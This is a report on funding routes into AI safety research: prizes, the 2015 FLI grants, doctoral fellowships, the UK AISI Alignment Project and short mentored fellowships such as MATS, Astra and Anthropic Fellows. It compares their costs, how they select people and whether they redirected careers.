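All of these contests cost less per entry than BlueDot's average rapid grant of about $3,200. This comparison makes the contests look like better value than they are, because it leaves out the organisers' time and counts a hasty 500-word essay the same as a finished benchmark. It also leaves out the losers' unpaid work, which sponsors should take into account if they want those entrants to come back.

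More entries also did not mean better results. The Inverse Scaling Prize got about half as many entries as ELK and paid a fifth as much, but it produced public datasets that Google's researchers soon used to correct its main finding. ELK produced families of proposals and counterexamples, which can save later researchers from repeating ideas that ARC has already refuted. The AI Alignment Prize produced posts that shared no common question, though some were influential. A sponsor who cannot expect a solution should therefore make failed attempts useful by asking for entries in a comparable form and publishing the reasons they failed.

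It is much harder to say which contest was best at finding people. ELK has the strongest individual cases, and its design may have helped, because entrants had to learn how ARC thinks before they could win. It also gave awards to more than fifty proposals, so a promising beginner could get noticed without beating the field's best researchers. But its winners are also the easiest to recognise years later, and someone who looked up all 99 submissions to the Inverse Scaling Prize might find just as many strong cases.

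### Why organisers turned toward paying people

Most of these contests were planned to end on a fixed date, but the AI Alignment Prize was not. Its organisers discussed with readers of *Announcement* why they were ending it. Slepnev, who had proposed stopping, said it was not fun to run a project that wasn't growing. He thought the prize offered too little money and prestige, since few people would do good alignment work for a chance at $5,000, but he expected ten times the money to attract mostly bad entries.

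Some readers had a different explanation. One who had felt discouraged in the second round suggested that about thirty people had tried alignment research because of the prize, then given up when they saw how polished the winning entries were. Another stopped paying attention because the winners seemed to be people who would have done the work anyway. If they were right, rewarding the best work each time made the contest less attractive to the people it might have redirected.

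Other readers thought the organisers had given up too soon. One, a doctoral student, had hoped to enter once there was more to write up. The prize ran for a year in short rounds, each announced as the previous one ended, which left such students little time. Mowshowitz promised a post on the prize's lessons, but a reader who later looked for it could not find it.

By the end of the discussion, Slepnev had come to think the money would be better spent on bringing more people into the field than on a prize for the best work. He thought beginners needed gradual rewards, such as a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring, more than a single high-stakes contest. Readers pointed out that the few researchers who could mentor newcomers were already busy, and that money was unlikely to give them more time.

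## University grants and doctoral fellowships for AI safety

University grants and doctoral fellowships provide steady pay and, usually, a supervisor, which Slepnev thought beginners needed more than a contest. Funders have tried both in AI safety since 2015, differing mainly in how much they specified about the research. Some paid for projects on named problems, while others chose promising students and let them decide what to study.

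### The first call for proposals

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk, impressed by how many leading AI researchers had signed it, gave FLI $10 million for such research. Nearly 300 applicants sought grants. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, FLI chose 37 teams and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years. One award, for a research centre at Oxford, accounted for $1.5 million of that.

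The call covered law, economics and policy as well as computer science. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main scientific society for AI, proposed to study how a system can recognize situations its designers never anticipated. Other teams worked on human control of weapons and the economic effects of AI.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's grants because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes these as the first grants aimed explicitly at bringing mainstream academics into AI safety. Open Philanthropy therefore worried that professors whose proposals were rejected might never try the subject again.

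FLI's grant terms may have put off some of the researchers it most wanted. It capped overheads, the share a university takes for its own costs, at 15%, and advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Some applicants from leading institutions with strong proposals then dropped out between rounds. GiveWell suspected that the small budgets and long forms had contributed, and that these departures might partly explain why few of the winning projects dealt with deep learning, the technique behind most of today's AI systems. Open Philanthropy had no chance to ask these applicants why they left. But professors with plenty of other funding had the least reason to accept the terms, and many deep-learning researchers had such funding in 2015.

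### What the 2015 grants bought

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) reports more than 40 academic publications in the first year and a half. This is a respectable number for 37 young projects, but it includes any papers the professors would have published without the grants.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) is more useful because it assesses which projects needed the money. Open Philanthropy considered four of the 37 projects particularly likely to help the field grow, and another nine promising and unlikely to have happened without the competition. Eight more went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, which had taken up AI risk early, and Open Philanthropy thought they would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway. These are the rough impressions of a funder that had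 not studied the projects in depth, and its main judge, Daniel Dewey, had helped FLI run the competition. Even a sympathetic insider identified only nine projects as both promising and dependent on the competition, although some of the other 28 may have qualified.

Open Philanthropy also tried to work out which projects its own contribution had paid for. About eight projects had not been set to receive funding when it decided to give, so its grant came to roughly $150,000 for each. Six of these went fairly well in their first year, and two made less progress than expected. In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought FLI would have been very unlikely to fund such projects without its grant, but by 2017 it thought FLI might have funded some of them by giving the others less. Open Philanthropy had sat in on the panel's final meeting, so a funder with less access would find it very hard to trace its own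 money this way.

The grants may have had larger effects elsewhere. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and one of the grantees, argued for including similar language in a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Open Philanthropy came to think that academics like him may have somewhat more influence over such calls than it had expected. But the NSF had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, which cost far less than $7 million.

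Open Philanthropy became somewhat more worried about researchers relabelling existing work as AI safety, and the small budgets probably made this more tempting. Many projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy estimated was less than the cost of one graduate student. That is too little for a professor to build a new line of research, but it can easily supplement the funding for an existing one.

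### Fellowships with a broad mandate

A year later Open Philanthropy started its AI Fellowship, which Dewey also oversaw. It supported doctoral students in machine learning for up to five years and did not ask them for a specific project. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* describes a "broad mandate" for fellows to work out which research would be most valuable and then act on their conclusions. The funder also wanted to build a community and planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year.

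A student who doesn't have to promise a safety project has one less reason to relabel other work as safety research. Applicants may still be tempted to exaggerate, because Open Philanthropy selected partly for interest in making the long-term effects of AI a central focus of research, and an interest is as easy to exaggerate as a project.

| Class | Fellows | Estimated total | Per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
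| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

The 2020 figures come from Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, and the rest come from Open Philanthropy's announcements of the 2019, 2021 and 2022 classes. The programme committed about $8.7 million to 40 students in total. The figure for the 2022 class, which seems to have been the last, probably looks low because FLI paid half the cost of some fellows.

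Open Philanthropy accepted about one in 26 fellowship applicants in 2018 and one in 99 in 2021. Machine learning students this competitive would very likely have found a place and a salary elsewhere, but Open Philanthropy was willing to fund them anyway. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) describes a stipend of $40,000 a year plus tuition and fees, and invites students who already have funding to apply if the mission and the community appeal to them. For those students, the award mostly replaced other funding. It could still free them from relying on a supervisor's grant, but that would change their research topic only if they wanted to change it.

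### The class of 2018

The seven 2018 fellows have had the longest time to move into safety research. Open Philanthropy's announcement describes what each was working on when chosen, and their later careers are largely public.

Three of the seven fellows were already working on problems close to AI safety. Aditi Raghunathan wanted to make machine-learning systems provably reliable, even when someone tries to fool them. Felix Berkenkamp was designing ways for robots to learn without doing anything dangerous in the process, and Ruth Fong was trying to explain what neural networks represent internally. The other four did less closely related work. Chris Maddison worked on the mathematics of statistical models, Jon Gauthier on how people learn language, and Michael Janner on flexible problem-solving in machines. Noam Brown had built a program that beat top poker players.

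Raghunathan and Fong kept up these interests in posts at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton, and Berkenkamp went into industrial research at Bosch. Among the other four, Maddison moved most clearly toward safety. As a professor in Toronto, he helped write a 2023 paper on finding risky behaviour in AI agents built from language models. Brown went to OpenAI and became best known for models that reason at length before answering, work that mainly makes AI more capable. Gauthier moved into the neuroscience of speech, and Janner became known for a planning method.

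About three of the seven were doing safety-related work when they applied, and three or four have done it since. Both numbers would be lower, perhaps zero for 2018, if "safety" meant only preventing catastrophes caused by very capable AI. Under either definition, the fellowship seems to have selected able people, some of them already working on related topics, more than it changed the direction of their research. Seven people are too few to say much about the other 33 fellows, and Maddison might have written his paper without the fellowship.

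### Restricting the field

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began its own doctoral fellowships in 2021 and named them after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships* cover tuition and fees for five years and provide a stipend of $40,000 at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, plus $10,000 for research expenses. FLI also reimburses shortlisted applicants for application fees at up to five doctoral programmes, which helps it reach students before they have a supervisor.

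FLI requires fellows to work on "AI existential safety", meaning research to prevent AI from causing human extinction or some other catastrophe that permanently curtails humanity's potential. Preventing collisions between self-driving cars doesn't qualify unless it belongs to a coherent plan for reducing existential risk, and neither does making AI systems more competent in general. Under these rules, Brown would have needed a good explanation of how poker research served that goal. Within these limits, fellows choose their own problems.

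FLI also takes more care than Open Philanthropy did to fund work that would not happen otherwise. It accepts existing doctoral students only if they would otherwise lack funding for this kind of work. New students need only plan to do such work, so those already committed to it are eligible. Applicants for its postdoctoral fellowships must first find a mentor who promises in writing to support their research, according to Harvard University's *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*. This protects fellows from unwilling hosts but favours people who already know somebody in the field.

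FLI lists 15 doctoral fellows, eight of them from the class of 2022. Three members of that class, Stephen Casper, Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, worked together on a long paper about the weaknesses of the standard method of training language models with human feedback. A fourth, Zhijing Jin, is now an assistant professor in Toronto, and FLI lists eleven safety papers under her laboratory's name. If the fellowship helped her get that post, it will also have contributed to her students' research. One of the eleven papers appeared at a conference in 2022, the same year as her fellowship class, so she had probably started on such questions before FLI funded her.

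The most unusual condition of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) fellowship is that fellows agree to donate half of all pay, including stock options, from any job they take at a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI within two years of finishing. FLI wants a research community without financial conflicts of interest, and it considers joining such a company harmful on balance, even on a safety team. Many other funders would consider such a move a success. The condition makes the fellowship less attractive to students who hope to work at these companies, which employ many of the people doing safety research, so some good candidates will presumably apply elsewhere.

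The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is not taking fellowship applications in the autumn of 2026. According to FLI's *Fellowships*, the institute is pausing the programme to reassess its direction and has not set a date for reopening it. Students who planned a doctorate around the award now have to find other funding.

### One year and $150,000

To bring people into the field faster, OpenAI joined with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt in December 2023 to announce $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $100,000 to $2 million to laboratories, non-profits and individuals. It also offered graduate students a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*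 pointed out that at least half the money came from Schmidt's philanthropy.

OpenAI hurried because it believed superintelligence could arrive within ten years. It promised decisions within four weeks of the deadline. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it particularly wanted people who were new to the field. It named some research directions, such as using AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems, but was open to others.

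OpenAI's fellowship paid almost as much for one year as NSF's graduate fellowship pays for three. The large sum makes sense if students mainly lack computing power, which they need for experiments on large models and which an ordinary stipend doesn't cover. A single year of funding is less suited to redirecting a career, because the student then returns to her supervisor's grant halfway through a thesis that the supervisor may not want to fund. OpenAI was also a less stable sponsor than a university. In May 2024, five months after announcing the fellowship, it broke up the Superalignment team that had designed the programme. There seems to be no public evaluation of what the recipients worked on next.

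### Asking other disciplines

Most of the newer calls for proposals name the research problems they will fund. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research listed the areas it wanted to fund, and the Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* does the same, with grants of typically $30,000 to $100,000. UK AISI's Alignment Project has gone furthest in trying to describe the problems in terms that people outside the field would recognise.

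Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, explained the reasoning in an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up with him as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Irving estimates that people have spent only a few thousand person-years on alignment, mostly on a handful of approaches. In theoretical computer science, a single idea has sometimes turned a hopeless problem into an easy one. Alignment may have similar ideas still to be found because few kinds of expert have looked at it, and a complexity theorist or an economist might see them sooner than another alignment researcher would. Irving thinks these experts stay away partly because scientists like well-posed problems and alignment's concepts are fuzzy. He proposes writing the problems in the language of each discipline.

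*The Alignment Project by UK AISI* accordingly divides the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) research agenda into questions for particular disciplines, advises readers to go straight to their own, and concentrates on areas that AISI thinks the safety community underrates. In terms of the switching inequality, AISI is lowering C, the cost of moving, as well as offering money. Myers found that scientists mostly answer calls close to their past work, so AISI can lower C for an economist by describing a part of alignment that is already close to economics.

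The first round of grants lets professors take part without leaving their fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, known for studying how rules and information shape people's choices, will use their grant to apply the same tools to AI systems. They will ask, for example, what happens if designers make a system forget some of what it has learned about its user. At Stanford, John Duchi, Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari will study what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

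AISI also made it easy to apply. The first stage required two statements of up to 500 words and a short budget, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks with a "research sponsor", an expert who helped them improve the proposal. This avoids much of what went wrong in 2015, when long application forms for small sums apparently drove people away.

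UK AISI received about 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so most applicants who completed the longer second stage received funding. New partners joined, including OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, and the budget grew from £15 million to £27 million. Schmidt Sciences, another of Eric Schmidt's philanthropies, helped fund the project and advertised it to researchers.

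This is a strong response for an unfamiliar subject, and the range of institutions suggests that it came from well beyond the researchers who usually work on it. But the number of applications doesn't distinguish professors new to alignment from those who have worked on it for years. Some of the money certainly went to people already committed to the subject, including an award to LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI. Another award will fund tests, on larger systems, of a training method that one of the grantees had already developed. The team will also examine whether the method makes AI easier to steer toward safe behaviour, which could be a real change of direction or a new use for work that was going ahead anyway.

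AISI's grants average about £450,000 and carry stricter conditions than any of the fellowships. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee reports progress against agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. Applicants must have authority to apply on behalf of an organisation, so most students and postdocs can get this funding only if a professor hires them, and they will then usually work on someone else's research question.

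It isn't clear what the newcomers can do when their grants end. When AISI announced the awards, it said a second round would open in the summer. By August it thought a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Irving has since left AISI, for family reasons, to co-found Resolution, a research organisation. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he described AISI's alignment work as a bet on building the field and his new organisation as "pivoting more to the machines". He expects AI to take over theoretical work relatively early, because a computer can check a proof. If he is right, a funder has less reason to spend years training theorists and more reason to hire people who can already pose good questions.

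### A free award and a tied award at the same price

Three years of a typical FLI project under the 2015 grants cost $180,000, about the same as the $178,000 for a fellow in the first class of the 2018 fellowships. The grant paid for part of a professor's time on a stated problem, while the fellowship paid for up to five years of a talented student's time without committing the student to a topic.

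Suppose a foundation makes ten tied awards and ten free fellowships. Half of the tied projects would have gone ahead anyway, and each of the other five adds three years of work on the problem before everyone returns to what they were doing, for a total of 15 years. Suppose also that a student whom a free fellowship turns toward the problem works on it for ten years, counting the rest of her doctorate and the start of her career. The fellowships would add 20 years if they redirected two of the ten students and 10 years if they redirected one. If Maddison was the only student in the class of 2018 who changed direction, and the fellowship caused the change, the rate was one in seven. At that rate, ten fellowships would add about 14 years, almost as many as the tied awards.

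These assumptions may overstate the free award's advantage, since a doctoral student hired on a tied grant may also come to like the problem and stay. They also leave out a benefit of the free award, which is that the fellow may choose a better problem than the funder would have. When Open Philanthropy picked its first fellows, the kind of language-model agents that Maddison later helped to test did not exist, so no call for proposals in 2018 could have named them. GiveWell had similarly said of the 2015 grants that it was too early to know which directions would matter.

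A funder that knows what work it wants done within three years should therefore fund the project, and check what the applicant would have done without the grant. If it mainly wants more people thinking about a problem that nobody has yet stated well, an unrestricted fellowship is better, provided it selects students who are curious about the problem but not yet working on it. Open Philanthropy's criteria rewarded academic excellence and existing interest, so they were better suited to finding people who would succeed than people whose plans would change.

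## Short mentored fellowships in AI safety

In a short mentored fellowship, a newcomer works full time under an experienced researcher for three to six months, and by the end both have a better idea of whether the newcomer should continue. A doctoral fellowship, by contrast, commits a funder to years of support before anyone knows whether the student will take to the problem. MATS, a non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London, has supported more than 500 researchers through short fellowships since late 2021.

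### From 2,203 applicants to 120 places

MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a programme for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the largest MATS had run. Any adult could apply, regardless of background or experience in AI safety. According to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied and 126 (5.7%) received offers. These figures come from an unsigned set of analyses that draw on MATS's internal records. Parts of the set appear to be machine-generated, and its text sometimes contradicts its tables, but the number of offers is consistent with MATS's own figure of 120 fellows.

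Selection had three stages. Applicants first described their background and motivation and chose broad research tracks, and a language model screened out the 10% who clearly fell short. A language model then scored the rest against a rubric, which eliminated about 60% of them. The remaining 804 applied to particular "streams", each a research agenda led by one or more mentors. The mentors reviewed these applications, tested or interviewed some of the applicants, and ranked 189 they would accept.

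About three-quarters of applicants chose the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI systems. MATS scored them with the formula

score = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S

where R stands for research skills, T for technical skills such as programming and mathematics, and S for soft skills. R also depended on the applicant's field. MATS counted it in full if her experience matched the streams she wanted, but multiplied it by 0.85 if her experience was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. An applicant with 4 points on everything would therefore score 4.0 with directly relevant experience, 3.7 from an adjacent field and 3.2 from a distant one.

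This is reasonable if mentors want results within twelve weeks, but it favours people who already work near the problem over equally able people from elsewhere. MATS does advertise outside the field. Eric (2025), who works there, sent a notice about the summer programme to a mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms.

Mentors ranked 15.2% of returning summer applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-timers, according to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. About 26% of the summer applicants had applied before. They may have improved since their last attempt, or perhaps only the stronger unsuccessful applicants tried again. Either way, someone who applies to the same programme twice is probably also looking for other ways into the field.

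For the programme that starts in January 2027, MATS tests applicants for empirical research on research taste (judgement about which questions to pursue) and gives them a programming test that takes three to five hours. Applicants and mentors then rank each other, and a matching process uses the rankings to decide offers.

### Three months, and often a year

MATS summer fellows received $15,000, a computing budget of $12,000, housing, meals and travel. For the January programme, MATS has raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and offers up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical tracks. A technical fellow could cost $67,200 over three months, before housing and meals. That is still a small award, but it equals nearly two years of an NSF graduate stipend.

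Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who follows the project, helps when it stalls, and passes on problems the fellow may not want to raise with her mentor. Fellows traditionally write a research plan midway through and present their results at a symposium at the end.

About 75% of MATS fellows continue past the first twelve weeks into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which they receive based on their mentor's endorsement and a blind review of their work. MATS estimates that extensions make up about 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme. Its alumni figures therefore mostly cover people who were supported for most of a year, and a funder who copied only the first twelve weeks should expect weaker results.

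Money alone cannot expand the programme much, because mentors are scarce. In a MATS survey of Winter 2023–24 mentors, 95% said that taking on another fellow would have slowed their own research. Research managers help a little. The median mentor credited them with four extra productive hours over ten weeks.

After the summer of 2023, MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, because alumni said in a survey that they would have come for $2,160 a month on average. The saving paid for about 18 more fellows. MATS pointed out that the survey missed people who had stayed away because the pay was too low, and it had heard of one such person. The cut was still sensible because MATS had far more good applicants than places. Freeman and colleagues' figures favoured more NSF fellowships over larger ones for the same reason.

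### What MATS alumni went on to do

The most detailed record of outcomes is a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four programmes, which ran between late 2021 and summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One respondent (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities, that is, on making AI systems more powerful. Two others who chose that category replied too late to be included in the statistics.

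More than half of the alumni did not respond to the survey, and those who had left the field had less reason to respond. The 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni, and the 78% of respondents who worked on alignment amount to 56 people. If none of the other alumni worked on alignment, the true share would be 36%. It is probably much higher, since busy alignment researchers also leave surveys unanswered.

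MATS's later figures cover more people but come with less explanation. In January 2026, MATS reported that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. Its website now gives 75% for those who took part before 2026. A survey in the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 responses, but the unsigned analysis of it is hard to use because its table shows every respondent from one cohort working at a frontier AI company and 94% of the same people working at an AI safety organisation.

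High shares like these would mean little if the fellows had been heading into the field anyway. At the start of the Winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its 63 fellows what they would most likely have done otherwise. About 24% said alignment research without a mentor and 13% said alignment research with one, so more than a third expected to work on alignment that winter regardless. Another 21% said they would have worked at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% would have taken classes. The fellowship had more chance of redirecting these two groups, though they too could have applied for alignment jobs afterwards.

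In the 2024 survey, 68% of responding MATS alumni had published alignment research during or after the programme, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong. Asked what MATS had contributed, 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. This figure combines people who were fairly sure with people who could not rule it out. Others said MATS had brought publication forward, 10% by more than six months and 14% by one to six months.

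About 30% of survey respondents would have come without any stipend. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of such programmes, treats this as possibly the survey's most significant finding. It suggests that many fellows were highly motivated before they arrived, but it shows only that the stipend made no difference to whether they came. The mentor, the office and the other fellows could still have changed what they did next. Some of those who would have accepted little or nothing had savings or a job to return to, and some counted the free housing and food as pay. A programme could therefore save money by asking applicants what they need, as long as those who ask for more don't lose their places.

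A few alumni thought MATS had harmed them or were unsure that it had helped. One said the programme had slightly hurt their relationship with their doctoral supervisor, and another left feeling out of place in the field. A funder would count a third as a success, because they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, but this person was unsure the change was for the better.

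### Alumni of several programmes

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. Clay estimated that about 80% were working in AI safety. About 4.5%, or 30 people, were at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. Clay warns that the 80% was a quick estimate, made partly with AI tools and without a formal definition of safety work. The sample also includes only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field may be less likely to list it.

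Clay's better-documented finding is that 21.5% of fellows had done more than one fellowship. About 12% had done another before the one Clay was studying, and 11% did another afterwards. Of the 84 ERA fellows in the data, 20% went on to another programme. Several programmes can therefore count the same person as a success. One commenter on the post thought doing more than one fellowship was fine, since some people need six months to change career and others need three.

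Two programmes can also count the same organisation as an achievement. One respondent to the MATS survey wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS" (MATS quotes the reply in full). Alumni of AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme that puts newcomers into project teams, also list Apollo among the projects they started with people they had met there. Both claims may be right if Apollo needed both programmes, but a donor who added up the programmes' achievements would count Apollo twice.

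### Counting people who changed direction

Two programmes have tried to count how many participants changed career because of them. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin, tracked 101 participants from three online camps. They looked for people who had published nothing before the camp and had since published on AI or AI safety, not counting the camp project or any work that grew out of it. They found 21, of whom 8 had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields. Those 8, or 7.9% of all participants, had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

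In a separate survey, 4 of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment work, and 8 more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Because satisfied alumni are more likely to reply, Holton and Yagudin also calculated a lower limit for the share of participants the camp redirected. Assuming it redirected none of those who didn't answer, the share would be 4 of 249, or 1.6%. They settled on an estimate of 5% to 10%.

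The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and Arb's directors were camp alumni, but the method is stricter than asking where alumni work now. One weakness is that young people with no publications often publish within a few years anyway. Some of the eight may already have been planning to enter the field.

From the rate, a funder can estimate the cost of redirecting one person:

cost per person redirected = total spending ÷ (participants × share redirected)

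If a camp for 100 people costs $300,000 and redirects 5% of them, each redirected person costs $60,000. If the camp costs $60,000 and redirects 10%, each costs $6,000. Holton and Yagudin put the likely range at $12,000 to $30,000. These figures cover only a person's entry into the field, and someone else then has to pay them to do research.

BlueDot, the training organisation that now makes career grants, has a similar record for the AI alignment course its staff ran in 2022. *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* compares what 342 people were doing when they were accepted with what they were doing about two years later. At the start, 18 were working on AI safety. By early 2024, BlueDot found 123 doing so more or less full time, an increase of 105. Of the 105, 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and BlueDot believes most of those 20 would not have entered the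 field without the course.

This is better evidence than the MATS survey in one respect, because BlueDot relied on what people wrote about their plans before the course, so later events could not have influenced their answers. It is not conclusive, because people who apply for an alignment course are already curious, and the field was hiring many more people by 2024. The other 85 already wanted to work in AI safety before the course. BlueDot says it helped them find good roles sooner, which may be true but is much harder to check.

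The 20 people are about 6% of those who received places, close to the 8% at AI Safety Camp. The course cost roughly £440 a student, or about £7,500 for each of the 20. Unlike MATS, both programmes accepted most applicants, at least in some years. This may be why they could find people to redirect, since a programme that accepts one applicant in twenty can fill its places with people who are already heading into the field.

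Bootcamps recruit at a similar stage. ML4Good runs free residential courses for people starting a career in AI safety or moving into it from another field. It says its alumni have gone on to the UK's AI institute, the European Commission and MATS, among other places. The list shows that some graduates go on to a longer fellowship before they find a job, but it isn't enough to calculate a success rate.

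### Fellowships linked to AI companies

AI companies now run or support fellowships of their own. Anthropic began with a pilot for 10 to 15 people and has since taken more than 200. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship, which pairs fellows with senior researchers. The terms in late 2026 differ a good deal:

| Programme | Length | Stipend per month | Computing per month | Reported outcome |
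|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 3 months | $6,400 | Up to $8,000, or $16,000 on technical tracks | 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in the field |
| Astra | About 5 months | $8,400 | About $15,000 | Over 80% of the first cohort work full time in AI safety |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | About $16,700 | About $15,000 | Over 35% joined Anthropic full time |

The Astra figures come from Constellation and its *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. Anthropic's stipend is $3,850 a week in the United States, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*.

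Anthropic pays about 2.6 times as much as MATS, which probably widens the range of people who can consider applying. A software engineer with a well-paid job has a high V₀ in the switching inequality, so $6,400 a month may mean a large pay cut while $16,700 may not. The higher pay also attracts people who mainly want a job at Anthropic and for whom the fellowship is partly a four-month job interview.

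Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship, that those it hired went to work on AI safety, and that many others found safety work elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute would nonetheless see the hires as a drawback. The hiring rate may also become harder to interpret, because the fellowship no longer covers only safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems among the tracks for January 2027. A fellow who joins Anthropic from one of these tracks might work on making its models faster rather than on safety.

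OpenAI started a similar programme in September 2026. It provides fellows with a stipend, computing resources, mentors and optional desks at Constellation until February 2027. The fellows are still working, so there are no outcomes to report yet.

### What the fellowship adds

If these programmes do help people enter the field, a funder needs to know how, because some kinds of help are much cheaper than others. A month of supervised work might be enough for fellows who mainly lack a reference, but even three months may be too short for those who lack skill. In the 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 respondents credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional contacts and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The text beneath these figures ranks skill behind contacts and credentials, although skill has the highest count.

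The evidence that fellows gain skill comes mostly from the fellows themselves. Fellows in the Winter 2023–24 programme thought they had improved by about 1.5 points out of 10 in technical depth and 1.9 in breadth of knowledge. Their mentors thought that 77% of those they assessed could write a first-author paper for a leading conference within a year. But many fellows were already strong when they arrived. More than a quarter had a doctorate or were working on one, and 40% had a perfect score on the programming test, compared with 15% of applicants. Nobody seems to have tested fellows before and after the programme, though this would be fairly easy. A former engineer thought an ordinary job would have taught more engineering, so whether a fellowship is the better training may also depend on which skill the field needs.

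Fellows' gains in contacts are better documented. MATS asked the same fellows at the start and end of the programme how many people in AI safety they could approach for advice, and how many they could ask to collaborate. Both numbers rose by five for the median fellow. Fellows could not see their earlier answers the second time, and remote fellows gained fewer contacts, as one would expect if meeting people in Berkeley made the difference. Among alumni surveyed in 2024, 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS, and 82% rated their peers as a major source of value, compared with 72% for their mentors. Still, 15% had made none of the kinds of connection MATS asked about.

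Cheaper programmes can also introduce participants to peers. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* reports, from interviews with participants in early camps, that mentors added surprisingly little unless they put in many hours, and most did not. Several participants still left with new ideas they were excited to pursue. MATS alumni also reported that the least useful mentors were usually those with little time or experience. A programme that cannot find enough committed mentors might therefore do better to bring good newcomers together than to assign each of them a busy expert.

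Employers may value a reference most. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who put more weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a strong recommendation from a colleague they trusted, than on credentials, interviews or even publications. Academic references helped little because, one said, "every professor says their students are brilliant". This gives mentored fellowships a clear advantage over prizes and unsupervised grants, which leave nobody able to describe how the person works. MATS has an interest in this finding, but it is not simply repeating what its alumni say, since only 21 of them mentioned a reference in its survey.

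Three months is often too short for the reference to be very informative, though. Employers told MATS that they struggled to distinguish fellows who could work independently from those who did well only under close supervision. Some wanted longer projects. Others suggested four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. References also help people get into the programme. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), the overview of the unsigned analyses, found that a recommendation from someone at an AI safety organisation counted for more than any other type. Outsiders may therefore need to know someone in the field to get a fellowship that would introduce them to it.

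The name of the fellowship can also act as a signal, even without a mentor's opinion. An employer who knows that MATS rejects most applicants may assume that anyone it accepted is good. In the 2024 survey, 38% of alumni said the programme had given them a recognisable credential. The signal should have grown stronger as the acceptance rate fell from 33% in the summer of 2022 to 4.3% in the summer of 2025, and MATS says that mentors' ratings and other measures of ability have risen over time. However, the overview found that average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four recent programmes. Mentors may expect more than they used to.

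Selection is also less precise than the low acceptance rate suggests. Information from MATS applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the programme. The programming test helped predict who got in but not how well they did. Some of this imprecision is unavoidable, since it is hard to predict differences within a group that already excludes the weakest candidates. But an employer learns much more from a mentor's assessment than from seeing "MATS" on a résumé. The credential mostly helps a fellow compete with other applicants, so it is the benefit most likely to lead to displacement.

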